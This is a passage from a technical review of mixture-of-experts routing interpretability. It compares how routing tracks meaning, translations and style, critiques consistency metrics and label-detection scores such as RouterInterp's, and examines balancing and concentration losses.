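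An overlap of 14.3% means that one of the four experts was the same. With equal loads, two unrelated tokens would share an expert only about 1.6% of the time, so the overlap is also far above chance, and the word itself may have helped determine the choice. The example has no control, such as "bank" in two different sentences about finance. It covers only one word in one pair of contexts, so it illustrates the measurement but doesn't establish a general tendency.

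### Words with similar meanings

Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, compared routing with human judgements of similarity. They used versions of the Switch Transformer with 8 to 128 experts per layer. The model has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. It sends each token to one expert. For each pair of words, they measured how similar the router's probabilities were for the two words and correlated this with people's ratings.

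In the encoder, the average correlation was 0.31 with ratings of association (as between "doctor" and "hospital") and 0.19 with ratings of strict similarity (as between "doctor" and "physician"). Routing by broad subject would produce this pattern, since associated words belong to the same subject even when they aren't interchangeable. In the decoder, the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.12.

On another set of word pairs, the researchers presented the words first alone and then in sentences. Context raised the encoder's average correlation from 0.28 to 0.38, and the gain was larger with 64 or 128 experts than with fewer. The decoder's average hardly changed, but context raised its correlation from 0.14 to 0.26 with 128 experts and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.15 with 32.

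The Switch Transformer study also used Words in Context and found that context affected routing most in the encoder's middle layers. The distributions for same-sense and different-sense pairs still overlapped considerably. The Switch Transformer is an old design, but its results fit those for DeepSeek-R1 and Mixtral. In all three, routing responds to meaning most clearly in the middle of the network, but far from completely.

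### Why whole sentences are harder to compare

Direct tests of ordinary paraphrases, meaning two sentences in one language with the same meaning, appear to be very rare. One reason is that routing happens token by token, and a token in one sentence may have no match in the other. When "The judge rejected the appeal" is paraphrased as "The appeal was thrown out", nothing corresponds to "judge", and "rejected" becomes two words in a different position. Tokenisers add to the problem by splitting some words into pieces, although Jiang and colleagues observe in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) that the pieces often go to the same expert.

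Most researchers therefore pool the routing over a whole passage and compare the totals. This removes the need to match tokens, but it discards which token went to which expert. If a router sends a sentence's noun to expert 1 and its verb to expert 2, then does the reverse for the paraphrase, the pooled routing matches perfectly even though every individual choice differs. Pooling also makes long texts look alike. Router H would spread any two long passages almost evenly over its four experts, so it would pass a pooled wording test that it fails word by word.

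Some indirect evidence suggests that pooled routing reflects meaning. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, used routing weights as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that should be similar for similar texts, and reported promising performance on 20 datasets without extra training. But an embedding only has to rank related texts above unrelated ones, so it can work well even when related texts use noticeably different experts.

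### Translations as extreme paraphrases

Translation keeps the meaning of a passage but changes nearly every word, so it is a demanding test of whether routing depends on wording. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the routing of English passages with that of their translations into 12 languages in four models. They averaged the router's probabilities over each passage because matching tokens across languages is difficult. They then measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two averages, adjusting for changes in gate entropy with depth.

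In most cases, the divergence was high in the first and last layers and low in between, the same pattern as in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. Bandarkar and colleagues also found that middle-layer routing was closer to the routing for English in languages the model understood better. In OLMoE, the correlation between divergence and reading-comprehension accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in every middle layer. It was weaker in gpt-oss-20b, at −0.40 to −0.60. Languages related to English may also be ones the model knows well, but the researchers obtained similar results with Chinese or French as the reference, so relatedness to English explains only part of the correlation.

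Low divergence between languages could simply mean that the middle layers ignore content, as Router C does. But when the researchers compared English medical and mathematical text with general English text, divergence was highest in the middle layers, which is evidence against this. The effect was weaker than the one for languages, and the texts differed in format as well as subject. Still, the middle layers seem to pass both tests, keeping similar experts when the language changes and using different ones when the subject does.

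*RA-MoE* (2026) reports a similar contrast for sets of experts associated with a whole task. For school mathematics problems in English, Chinese and Spanish, the average Jaccard similarity between languages in the middle layers of a DeepSeek-V2 model was 0.458, or about five shared experts out of eight. Random sets of eight from 64 experts would average 0.071. The similarity between the English sets for mathematics and for MMLU, an exam benchmark, was 0.054.

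The contrast is large, but some of the agreement could come from shared tokens, because digits are the same in all three languages and common in mathematics problems. The experts common to the three languages also received only about 18% of the routing weight, so a person who knew which experts these were would still know little about where most of the computation went.

### Two solutions to one problem

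In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) found a less favourable result for texts on the same subject by different authors. They examined how three mixture-of-experts models routed solutions that 60 models had written for 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use, then compared the sets by Jaccard similarity.

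The overlap was about 60% both for different models' solutions to the same problem and for one model's solutions to different problems. It was much higher for repeated solutions to one problem by one model. Which model wrote a solution therefore affected the routing about as much as the problem did. The solutions were not strict paraphrases, since two models may solve a problem by different methods, but the result suggests that routing depends on style as well as content.

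The 60% figure doesn't show that the routing was similar in absolute terms. If a model used all its experts equally, it would take 80% of them to account for 80% of use, and two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.67. Uneven use would make the sets smaller and lower the chance level. Comparing the three conditions is more informative than any single percentage.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick trace these difficulties to the router's arithmetic. If P is the router's matrix, then for two token vectors x and x′

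‖Px − Px′‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖x − x′‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Similar vectors must receive similar scores, but different vectors may receive either similar or different ones. Whether two paraphrases agree thus depends on whether the model has given them similar vectors by the time they reach the router. Similar scores do not guarantee identical experts, either. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place in the top k, a tiny change can swap them.

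### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Routing can also change between when a model reads a prompt and when it writes its answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the model Ling-mini pairs of prompts that matched in one respect and differed in another, such as two concepts explained in the same style. While reading, the model used its experts in nearly the same proportions for both prompts in each pair. Once it began to write, the proportions stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing during reading did not predict which pairs would diverge.

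In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, even unrelated prompts used the same experts. A difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon had nearly identical expert-use profiles until the model started to answer the question. In each of the last two layers, the researchers then kept only the 12 experts, out of 32, that a single handwritten paragraph used most. The model's error in predicting prompt text rose by less than 10% on four topics, but its error on generated answers rose substantially.

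They suggest that the late layers are preparing the start of the reply, which in gpt-oss begins with the same few tokens whatever the question. Removing the formatting that marks text as a conversation reduced the effect, and a model without a reasoning phase showed no comparable effect. If they are right, a wording test on prompts would show excellent agreement in these layers for a reason unrelated to meaning. Descriptions of experts should state whether they concern text the model reads or text it writes.

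### Other properties called consistency or stability

Several papers use "consistency" or "stability" for comparisons that do not involve meaning. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) adds random noise to a token's vector and calculates the Jaccard similarity between the experts selected before and after. This tests how close the choice was. Router H's top score exceeds the others by 4.57 and Router T's by only 0.69, so Router H would withstand far more noise, although its choices are arbitrary. The noise can also be large, though the paper calls it minimal. Its standard deviation in each dimension is up to 5% of the average vector length, so with 1,000 dimensions the noise can be about 1.6 times as long as an average vector.

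*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* measures how consistent the selection of experts for a token is from one layer to the next. Expert numbering is arbitrary, so the researchers first renumber each layer's experts to match those of the previous layer as closely as possible, then compute the Jaccard similarity between the sets selected in consecutive layers. The similarity was about 48% in a model with separate routers and about 79% in one where each block of four layers shares a router. For the top expert alone, the figures were 62% and 85.6%.

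The increase is unsurprising, because a token's vector changes gradually and a shared router applies the same rule to each version. The result for separate routers is more surprising. The model runs four of 16 experts, so unrelated choices with equal loads would give a similarity of about 0.16. The measured similarity is three times that, even though separate routers are almost independent in the paper's theoretical argument. Consistency across layers could make a description shorter, because one label might serve for several layers. It would not make the label easier to find, since a hash router repeated in every layer would score 100%.

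Routing is consistent across training runs if a second model, trained the same way from a different starting point, develops the same routing. Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, studied this in small recurrent networks trained on 82 cognitive tasks. Each of the three layers had three experts: a network of 16 neurons, a network of 32 neurons and a connection that did no computation. For each task, they calculated a complexity score by multiplying each expert's weight by the square of its size and summing the results. They then correlated the 82 scores between pairs of runs.

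The average correlation over 20 runs was 0.03 with ordinary training. It rose to 0.15 with a penalty for using larger experts, and to 0.71 when the penalty was also weaker for tasks the network had not yet learned. Randomly removing rarely used experts as well made the networks less dependent on them but lowered the correlation to 0.51. These correlations measure similarity in how much computation the networks use, not which experts they use. A layer that gives all its weight to the small network gets the same score as one that gives a quarter to the large network and the rest to the idle connection. In ordinary language models, all experts have the same size, so the measure would not distinguish them. Routing could also be legible despite a low correlation, because two routers could each be easy to describe but need different descriptions.

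Researchers also compare checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different stages of training. The OLMoE paper defines "router saturation" as the share of a checkpoint's expert choices that match the finished model's choices on the same text. The term is easy to misread because "saturated" also describes a softmax whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Router H is saturated in the softmax sense, whether or not its choices changed during training.

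*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* offers some evidence that important routes form early. The researchers identified the 500 most common paths after 1.25% of training and allowed only those for the rest of training. Average accuracy was 48.9%, compared with 48.7% without the restriction. The early paths were evidently good enough. However, the model could adapt to them, so the result does not show that an unrestricted model would have kept them.

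Bandarkar and colleagues use "routing consistency" for yet another quantity, the average Jaccard similarity between random pairs of tokens in the same passage. It was highest in the languages that the models handled worst, probably because few experts serve those languages. A high value here therefore suggests poor performance in a language.

The term "Gini consistency" causes a similar problem. A high Gini coefficient usually means unequal loads, but *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* describes its Gini score as the alignment of routing decisions across related tokens and treats a high value as good. The appendix that reports the scores gives no formula. If the calculation uses the loads of related tokens, Router C would get the highest score of the four example routers, because it sends every token to one expert.

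## Whether a written label predicts what an expert receives

The most direct way to measure legibility is to test whether a reader can predict the routing from a written label. A person or a language model first writes an expert label, which describes what the router sends to one expert. The reader, who may also be a person or a model, then uses the label to pick out that expert's inputs from a mixed set that the writer never saw. The reader's accuracy is the detection score, usually given as F1. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced this test for sparse autoencoder features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and other researchers have since adapted it to experts.

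### Coherence and coverage

An easier check is to show a judge the inputs an expert responds to most strongly, and ask whether they have something in common or whether a label fits them. This tests coherence but not coverage, because the judge never sees the rest of what the expert receives. It also can't reveal that a label is too broad, because the judge never sees inputs that go to other experts.

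In the running example, expert 1 of Router S receives 100 tokens from import statements and 100 from contract clauses. If its output is larger for import statements, its strongest inputs will all be import statements, and any judge would find them coherent. But a reader who applied the label "import statements" to all 800 tokens would find only half of the expert's tokens. Precision would be 1, recall 0.5 and F1 0.67. The label "import statements and contract clauses" has an F1 of 1. The label "code and law" covers all of the expert's tokens but also 200 that go to other experts, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

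The table gives the F1 of several labels for expert 1 under each router.

| Label for expert 1 | Router T | Router S | Router H | Router C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import statements | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Code | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Import statements and contract clauses | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Code and law | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| All text | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Routers T and S each have a short label that scores 1. For Router H, none of these labels scores higher than "all text", which gets 0.4 because the expert receives a quarter of the tokens. Router C's perfect score for "all text" is equally uninformative. A detection score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for always answering yes.

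In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) make the argument about coverage precise for neurons and similar units in vision and language models. They show that checking whether a label fits a unit's strongest inputs measures only recall. If a neuron responds only to pets, the label "animals" gets perfect recall, since every pet is an animal.

They then tested 18 metrics in two ways. One test made a correct label too narrow by removing a random half of the inputs it covered. The other made the label too broad by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many. A sound metric should fall in both cases. Precision often failed to fall when the label became too narrow, and recall never fell when it became too broad. F1 was one of five metrics that passed both tests. Correlation passed on ordinary samples, but when half of the sample came from the unit's strongest inputs,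 it failed to detect labels that were too broad.

### Labels from an expert's strongest passages

Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. They took one random 32-token passage from each of many documents in the Pile, two million tokens in all. Because a selected expert may add almost nothing to the model's internal state, they ranked the passages by the size of the expert's contribution:

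score of a passage for expert i = largest value of gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ over its tokens x

Here gᵢ(x) is the gate weight and ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. A token with a gate weight of 0.2 and an output of length 9 scores 1.8, which is higher than the 1.2 for a token with a gate weight of 0.6 and an output of length 2.

For each expert, they kept the 40 highest-scoring passages and gave 20 of them, with the expert's tokens marked, to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For up to five of the strongest tokens in each passage, they also gave the model the three vocabulary items that the expert's output promoted most. The model then wrote a single label of 3 to 12 words.

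The same model then judged whether the marked tokens in 20 other passages fitted the label. Ten came from the expert's own top 40, and ten were top passages for other experts in the same layer. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9.

The reader was given new passages, but they were as extreme as the ones used to write the label. Forty passages contain at most 1,280 tokens, while an OLMoE expert with an average load would receive about 250,000 of the two million tokens. The scores therefore cover at most about half a percent of the tokens an expert receives.

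Some labels were too narrow even for this small sample. One expert in OLMoE's last layer handled verbs that followed words such as "can" and "to". A few of its 20 passages contained verbs like "defeat" and "prevail", and the model wrote a label about verbs of achievement. The reader rejected ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", which gave a precision of 1, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. For another expert, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.". This expert also helped complete words such as "jungle", but its label mentioned only abbreviations and had a recall of 0.3.

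### The trigger-and-target test

Herbst and colleagues also generated new text from the labels. They picked ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, and Gemini wrote 20 short texts for each label. Every text had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". After checking the texts by hand, they ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each expert's output directly raised the model's score for the target word.

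In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or in the top eight. As a control, the researchers tested the same experts on texts written for other experts in the layer. The router did not select the labelled expert in 80% of those cases.

The control result is close to chance, because OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts for each token, so an expert with an average load goes unselected for 87.5% of tokens. The result for matching texts is more informative. A place in the top eight means little more than that the router selected the expert, but by chance this would happen for only one token in eight. The labels therefore predict selection on new text.

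However, the test checks only whether text that fits the label reaches the expert, which is a form of precision. The label "import statements" would score perfectly for expert 1 of Router S, even though it covers only half of the expert's tokens. Oikarinen and colleagues find that evaluations that generate inputs from a description have this weakness and so favour labels that are too narrow. The experiment also measures contributions without removing or altering the expert, so it provides only limited evidence that the expert caused the model's prediction.

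### Predicting routing from features

Lasy and colleagues designed RouterInterp so that its labels would cover more of what an expert receives. It builds each label from the sparse autoencoder features that make the router select the expert. This can work only if features predict routing well, as they did when the researchers compared them with word tables.

The features' advantage in that comparison could come partly from access to the model's internal activity, regardless of how that activity is represented. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of classifier, called a routing probe, on the activity without the autoencoder, keeping the same number of active values per token. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the average F1 was 0.59 for individual neurons and 0.54 for principal components (the directions in which the activity varies most), compared with 0.73 for features and 0.30 for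 the word table. In OLMoE, neurons scored 0.67 and principal components 0.68, compared with 0.74 for features. Most of the advantage over the word table thus comes from using internal activity, and the features add a further gain, which is larger in gpt-oss-20b.

The probes show that the features contain information about routing, but the probes themselves, like the router's own matrix, are not a usable description. Those for one layer of gpt-oss-20b have about 4.2 million weights, whereas a person needs a small selection of the features, described in words.

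### How RouterInterp writes a label

RouterInterp selects features by their effect on the routing margin:

mᵢ = sᵢ − τᵢ

Here sᵢ is expert i's score, and τᵢ is the kth highest score among the other experts. The router selects expert i when the margin is positive. In the running example, Router T's chosen expert has a margin of 0.69, and the others each have a margin of −0.69.

The estimated effect of feature f on the margin is

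cᵢf = z_f (d_f · ∇mᵢ)

where z_f is the feature's value, d_f is the direction that the feature adds to the token's vector, and ∇mᵢ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as that vector changes. If the value is 3 and the product in brackets is 0.3, the feature adds about 0.9 to the margin. If the margin is 0.7, removing the feature would lower it to about −0.2, and the router would no longer select the expert. This is an approximation, partly because removing a feature can change which other expert sets the threshold.

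A feature that raises the margin on every token would not help to distinguish the expert's inputs. The method therefore ranks features by a difference:

S = average of max(cᵢf, 0) when the router selects the expert − the same average when it does not

The ranking assigns each feature to at most one expert and keeps the top 45 features for each expert. In tests with probes restricted to a fixed set of features, it beat two simpler rankings at every set size. One compared how active a feature was on selected and unselected tokens, and the other compared the feature's direction with the expert's row in the router's matrix.

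For each of the 45 features, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) is given passages where the feature is active, some in which the router selects the expert and some in which it does not. If a feature responds to all opening brackets but the expert receives only those that follow a function name, the contrast should reveal the restriction. Herbst and colleagues gave their explainer only passages in which the expert was active, so it had no such contrast. Claude then merges the 45 groups into one description, combining those that show the same pattern.

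### How well the labels score

Lasy and colleagues tested each label on 100 passages. The router selected the expert for at least one token in 15 of them and for none in the other 85. They chose 15% because the average expert in both models receives 12.5% of tokens. They highlighted the expert's tokens in the 15 passages and a similar number of random tokens in the others. The reader, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated from 0 to 4 how well at least one highlighted token, in context, matched the label. A rating of 2 or more counted as yes.

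The table gives the average F1 for each method.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Table of the expert's 100 most frequent words | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Table that also uses the previous word | 0.31 | – |
| Label written from a list of words | 0.35 | – |
| Label written from a list of word pairs | 0.42 | – |
| Label written from passages with the highest router scores | 0.42 | – |
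| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp had the highest score in every layer tested. Its F1 on gpt-oss-20b is about 65% higher than the word table's. Lasy and colleagues reported a 57% advantage over token statistics in their conference abstract. Neither figure is a good measure of progress, because the word table scores barely higher than always answering yes. The table answers yes if any highlighted token is on the expert's list, and many experts' lists probably include common tokens such as "the" and the comma. RouterInterp's gain of about 18% over the best labels written without features is more informative.

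Labels based on word pairs had an average precision of 0.39 and recall of 0.59. Those based on whole passages had a precision of 0.30 and recall of 0.81, which suggests that they were too broad. RouterInterp's labels had a precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64. At those rates, a reader would find about 10 of the 15 routed passages and wrongly accept about 11 of the other 85. RouterInterp's labels did better than word pairs on both measures but had lower recall than whole passages. Lasy and colleagues' claim that precision and recall improve together only with features is therefore true only in comparison with word pairs.

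The 85 negative passages may also make the test easier than predicting ordinary routing. If passages are 32 tokens long and the router chooses independently for each token, an expert that receives an eighth of all tokens would be absent from only 1.4% of passages. Real routing is less random, but passages from which an expert receives no tokens are probably unlike the text it usually receives. A reader could reject them and still be unable to say which tokens within an ordinary passage go to the expert.

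### The cost of longer labels

Adding features makes labels more accurate but longer. Lasy and colleagues compared labels based on 1, 5, 15, 25 and 45 features, averaging over five layers of gpt-oss-20b. F1 rose steeply at first and then more slowly, while length grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to the label but only about 0.03 to F1. They stopped at 45 because they expected much longer labels to be harder to read without being much more accurate.

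At that rate, a label based on 45 features would be about 200 tokens, and the 32 labels for one layer would total about 6,400. A reader needs all 32 to tell which four experts will process a token, but only one to tell whether a passage suits a particular expert.

The second task is much harder than the detection test. Suppose the average hit rate of 64% and the implied false-alarm rate of about 13% also applied to single tokens. A reader who checked a token against all 32 labels would correctly name about 2.6 of the four selected experts and wrongly name about 3.6 of the other 28, so more than half of the reader's selections would be wrong.

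A long label can still be imprecise. One item in the label for the gpt-oss-20b expert that responds to injury words and diodes covers code, mathematics, legal citations and medical terminology, which would fit a large share of technical text. A score that ignores length gives a writer no reason to prefer a short label to a long one with nearly the same accuracy. Paulo and colleagues criticize methods for scoring features on similar grounds and plan to take length into account.

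### How the share of positives changes F1

F1 depends on how many test cases are positive, even if the reader's behaviour stays the same. Let b be the share of positives, h the hit rate (the same as recall), and a the false-alarm rate, which is the share of negatives that the reader wrongly accepts. Then

F1 = 2bh / (b + bh + (1 − b)a)

A reader who always answers yes has h = 1 and a = 1, so F1 is 2b / (1 + b). This is 0.67 when half the cases are positive, as in the test by Herbst and colleagues, and 0.26 when 15% are positive. A reader with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% scores 0.84 on the even split and 0.68 with 15% positives. The reader is equally good in both cases, but the second test has more negatives for each positive and therefore more false alarms for each hit.

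How far F1 falls when positives are rarer depends on the kind of error. A reader who finds two-thirds of the positives and makes no false alarms scores 0.8 whether positives make up 50% or 15% of the test. A reader who finds every positive but also accepts half of the negatives scores 0.8 at 50% but only 0.41 at 15%. Converting an F1 from one test to the other therefore requires knowing the precision and recall behind it.

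An even split also inflates the scores of labels that are too broad, especially in sparser models. A label that covers everything an expert receives, plus an equal amount of other text, has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 on ordinary text, whatever share of tokens the expert receives. On an even split with random negatives, its F1 would be 0.93 for an average OLMoE expert, which receives 12.5% of tokens, and 0.97 for an average Qwen3 expert, which receives 6.25%. The F1 is higher for Qwen3 because the extra text makes up a smaller share of the negatives.

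Herbst and colleagues found that sparser models scored higher and took this as a sign that the experts in those models were more coherent. The test could account for part of the difference, although the negative examples were passages that strongly represented other experts rather than random text.

### Why one method scored above 0.8 and then below 0.4

In RouterInterp's test, the method of Herbst and colleagues scored only 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE, where it did worse than the word table. The lower share of positives explains some of the low scores, but probably not all. The failed labels that Herbst and colleagues examined were mostly too narrow. Such labels raise few false alarms, so their scores drop little when the share of positives falls.

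The choice of extreme examples is a likely cause. The original test used an expert's strongest passages both to write the label and to check it, whereas the new test counted a passage as positive if the router selected the expert at least once. Paulo and colleagues measured the effect of such a change on more than 500 sparse autoencoder features. They divided each feature's active passages into ten groups by strength and tested labels on all ten. Labels written from the strongest passages were good at rejecting inactive passages, but their accuracy fell faster than that of other labels as the active passages became weaker, which a test limited to the strongest passages would not have shown.

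The OLMoE results fit the same explanation. Lasy and colleagues found that labels for 19% of the experts were so narrow that they scored exactly zero. The remaining labels must have averaged about 0.38, close to the score on gpt-oss-20b.

The reader in the new test was also stricter. Its instructions asked for conservative classification, warned against false positives, and required a highlighted token's role and context to match a specific pattern. Lasy and colleagues describe the original reader as accepting a rough fit, but that reader's instructions also required the label to describe the marked tokens and not just the topic, so the difference is one of degree. The two tests also used different models as readers.

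Some labels also describe what an expert contributes rather than what the router sends to it. For example, the label for OLMoE's role-playing-game expert describes the game terms that the expert promotes, although the router mostly sends it common words. A strict reader who sees "and" highlighted has good reason to reject the passage, because "and" is not a game term. The original reader evidently accepted many such passages, since this label had an F1 of 0.82.

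Ranking passages by contribution seems to have a modest effect on average. In gpt-oss-20b, labels written from passages with the highest router scores had an F1 of 0.417, only 0.034 higher than labels from the method of Herbst and colleagues. The two methods also gave the label-writing model different instructions and evidence, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

Label length is another confounding factor. Lasy and colleagues kept the original prompt, which limits labels to 12 words, while RouterInterp's labels could be as long as needed to cover the patterns. Twelve words are enough for a label like "import statements and contract clauses", but not to describe an expert that handles ten unrelated subjects. Some of RouterInterp's advantage may therefore come from its longer labels. Comparing the methods at the same label length would separate this effect from the benefit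 of using features.

The tests differed in all these ways at once, so the published scores do not show how much each difference contributed. They do show that a label can reach an F1 above 0.8 on an expert's strongest passages and still predict the expert's ordinary inputs poorly.

### How much one expert's score can vary

Even with a fixed method, a score for one expert is imprecise. If the true hit rate is 64%, an estimate from 15 positive passages has a standard error of 12 percentage points. Averaging over 32 experts reduces the standard error from this sampling to about two points.

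Evidence from sparse autoencoder features suggests that other choices matter too. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeatedly scored feature labels in two language models, changing the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the label, or the wording of the label. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

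ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Values of at least 0.75 count as good and values below 0.5 as poor. For detection scores, rewording the label gave 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other, and changing the model that wrote the label gave 0.75 and 0.85. Drawing new examples gave only 0.18 and 0.07. Average scores barely changed, however, and in the smaller model the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text, where 0.5 is chance.

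A comparison of average scores is therefore more trustworthy than a list of the best-described experts. The intraclass correlation can also be low because features differ little in quality. Their ranking would then be unstable even if individual scores were not very noisy. Experts may behave differently from features because each expert receives far more text than a typical feature is active on.

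Detection was still the most stable of the four tests that van der Ben and colleagues compared. But the tests for experts highlight the tokens in question, so they partly resemble fuzzing, where the reader judges whether the right tokens in a passage are marked. Fuzzing scores were unstable under every change, and rewording the label gave intraclass correlations of only 0.24 and 0.27. It would be worth repeating the experts' tests with new passages and reworded labels before relying on small differences in score.

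### People as readers

Language models did nearly all the reading in these tests, so their results show what a model can predict from a label. To check whether people would judge similarly, Lasy and colleagues took 150 passages, six for each of 25 experts in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Two people and the model independently judged whether each passage matched the expert's label.

The two people agreed on 81% of passages, and people agreed with the model on 86%. Two readers who usually answer no will often agree by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

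κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.49 between people and 0.60 between people and the model, with uncertainties of about 0.17 and 0.15. The model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, which supports using the model in their place for this task. But with a kappa of only 0.49, people often disagreed about whether a label applied, which limits how well any reader could use the label.

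Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well each of 81 feature labels fitted passages, using a four-point scale. The ratings had a moderate rank correlation of 0.59 with the model's detection scores. People's ratings here are closer to judgements of coherence than to predictions.

Lasy and colleagues report how often people agreed with each other and with the model, but not how accurately people predicted routing. People and the model could agree on a passage and both be wrong, and RouterInterp's labels for this layer had an F1 of only about 0.46 when the model read them. People also judged one label at a time, with the relevant tokens already highlighted, and the study had no comparison group without labels.

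In a direct test, people would predict which experts receive particular tokens in new text without highlights. Some would have the labels, and others would know only how often the router uses each expert. The difference in accuracy between the groups would show how much the labels help.

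## What happens when a measure becomes a training target or a design goal

Developers can train a router to score well on any measure they can compute from its probabilities, or design an architecture that raises the score. Training then tends to produce the routing that scores well while harming the model's predictions least, and a person may not be able to predict that routing.

### Training for concentration

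Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, rewarded even use of the experts overall and a confident choice for each token. In simplified form, their two extra loss terms are

uniformity = −(1/N) Σᵢ log Pᵢ

ambiguity = average over tokens of (1 − max pᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the average probability of expert i, and max pᵢ is the top expert's probability for one token. Lower is better for both terms. In the running example, their sum is 1.99 for Routers T and S, 1.42 for Router H and 3.49 for Router C. Training on these terms alone would therefore push a router away from topics and towards an arbitrary but confident division of the vocabulary.

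Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model at several weightings of these terms. Ambiguity fell from 0.61 without the terms to 0.26 at the heaviest weighting, and uniformity came close to its minimum. Average accuracy stayed between 50.2% and 51.0%. They expect lower ambiguity to make the experts' roles more interpretable, but they report only accuracy for this comparison.

Hussamuddin and Fayyaz treat the opposite change, a rise in gate entropy, as an improvement. When they let the input streams in their emotion-recognition network exchange information before reaching the gate, normalised gate entropy rose from 0.241 to 0.537 and the effective number of experts rose from 1.88 to 3.25, with no detectable change in accuracy. Three of the six original runs have routing data, and the one with the most concentrated routing was the most accurate of all six, at 71.6%. Hussamuddin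 and Fayyaz conclude that routing statistics should be used as a diagnostic, not an objective. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they changed the architecture and did not train on entropy.

### Three balancing losses compared

Pavlitska and colleagues trained on such measures in six networks that label street scenes. The importance loss penalises differences in the experts' total gate weight, the switch loss is the usual load-balancing term, and the entropy loss rewards high entropy in the expert assignments. The table averages results over the six networks, each with eight experts and top-2 routing. Accuracy is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in per cent.

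| Loss | Accuracy | Normalised load entropy | Patches sent to the busiest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | – | – |
| Importance | 67.3 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Switch | 66.8 | 0.97 | 41% |
| Entropy | 67.2 | 0.91 | 51% |

Without a balancing loss, one expert came to dominate, but two of the six networks were at least as accurate as they were with any of the losses. The switch loss spread the work most evenly but gave the lowest average accuracy of the three losses. The differences between the losses are small, and the study reports only one accuracy for each configuration.

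Plots of which experts handled each class of object showed the strongest collapse under the entropy loss, with a few experts handling most classes, even though load entropy was between 0.84 and 0.99 in every network. The entropy figures may not reflect which experts were actually selected. In one network, the busiest expert received 53% of patches, which would limit normalised load entropy to 0.965, but the reported value is 0.987.

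If the entropy is calculated from the router's probabilities, the two findings are compatible. Suppose a router gives four experts probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 for every token. The entropy is 1.999 bits out of 2, but top-1 routing sends every token to the first expert. An entropy loss would barely change these probabilities. The switch loss would be 1.04, also close to its minimum of 1, but it would keep lowering the first expert's probability until another expert's was higher. This could explain why the switch loss gave the most even use.

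Language models can reach nearly the same training loss with very different expert loads. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained models with 512 experts per layer, of which 26 ran for each token. In the layer they monitored, the effective number of experts used was 28 in one run, just above the minimum of 26, and 501 in another. The best training losses of these two runs were 4.1626 and 4.1624. A run with lighter balancing and a limit on the size of the router's scores effectively used 474 experts and reached a slightly lower loss of 4.119.

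### Training for a match with labels

A loss based on mutual information seems closer to legibility because it refers to categories that people understand. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mod-Squad*, used one in a vision model that performs several tasks, such as depth estimation and edge detection. They subtracted the mutual information between task T and expert E from the loss at each expert layer:

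L = Σ (weighted loss for each task) − w Σ I(T; E), with the second sum over layers

Since I(T; E) = H(E) − H(E|T), the extra term for mutual information between task T and expert E rewards even use of the experts overall and use of only a few experts within each task. Some earlier systems balanced the experts within every task, which pushes the mutual information towards zero.

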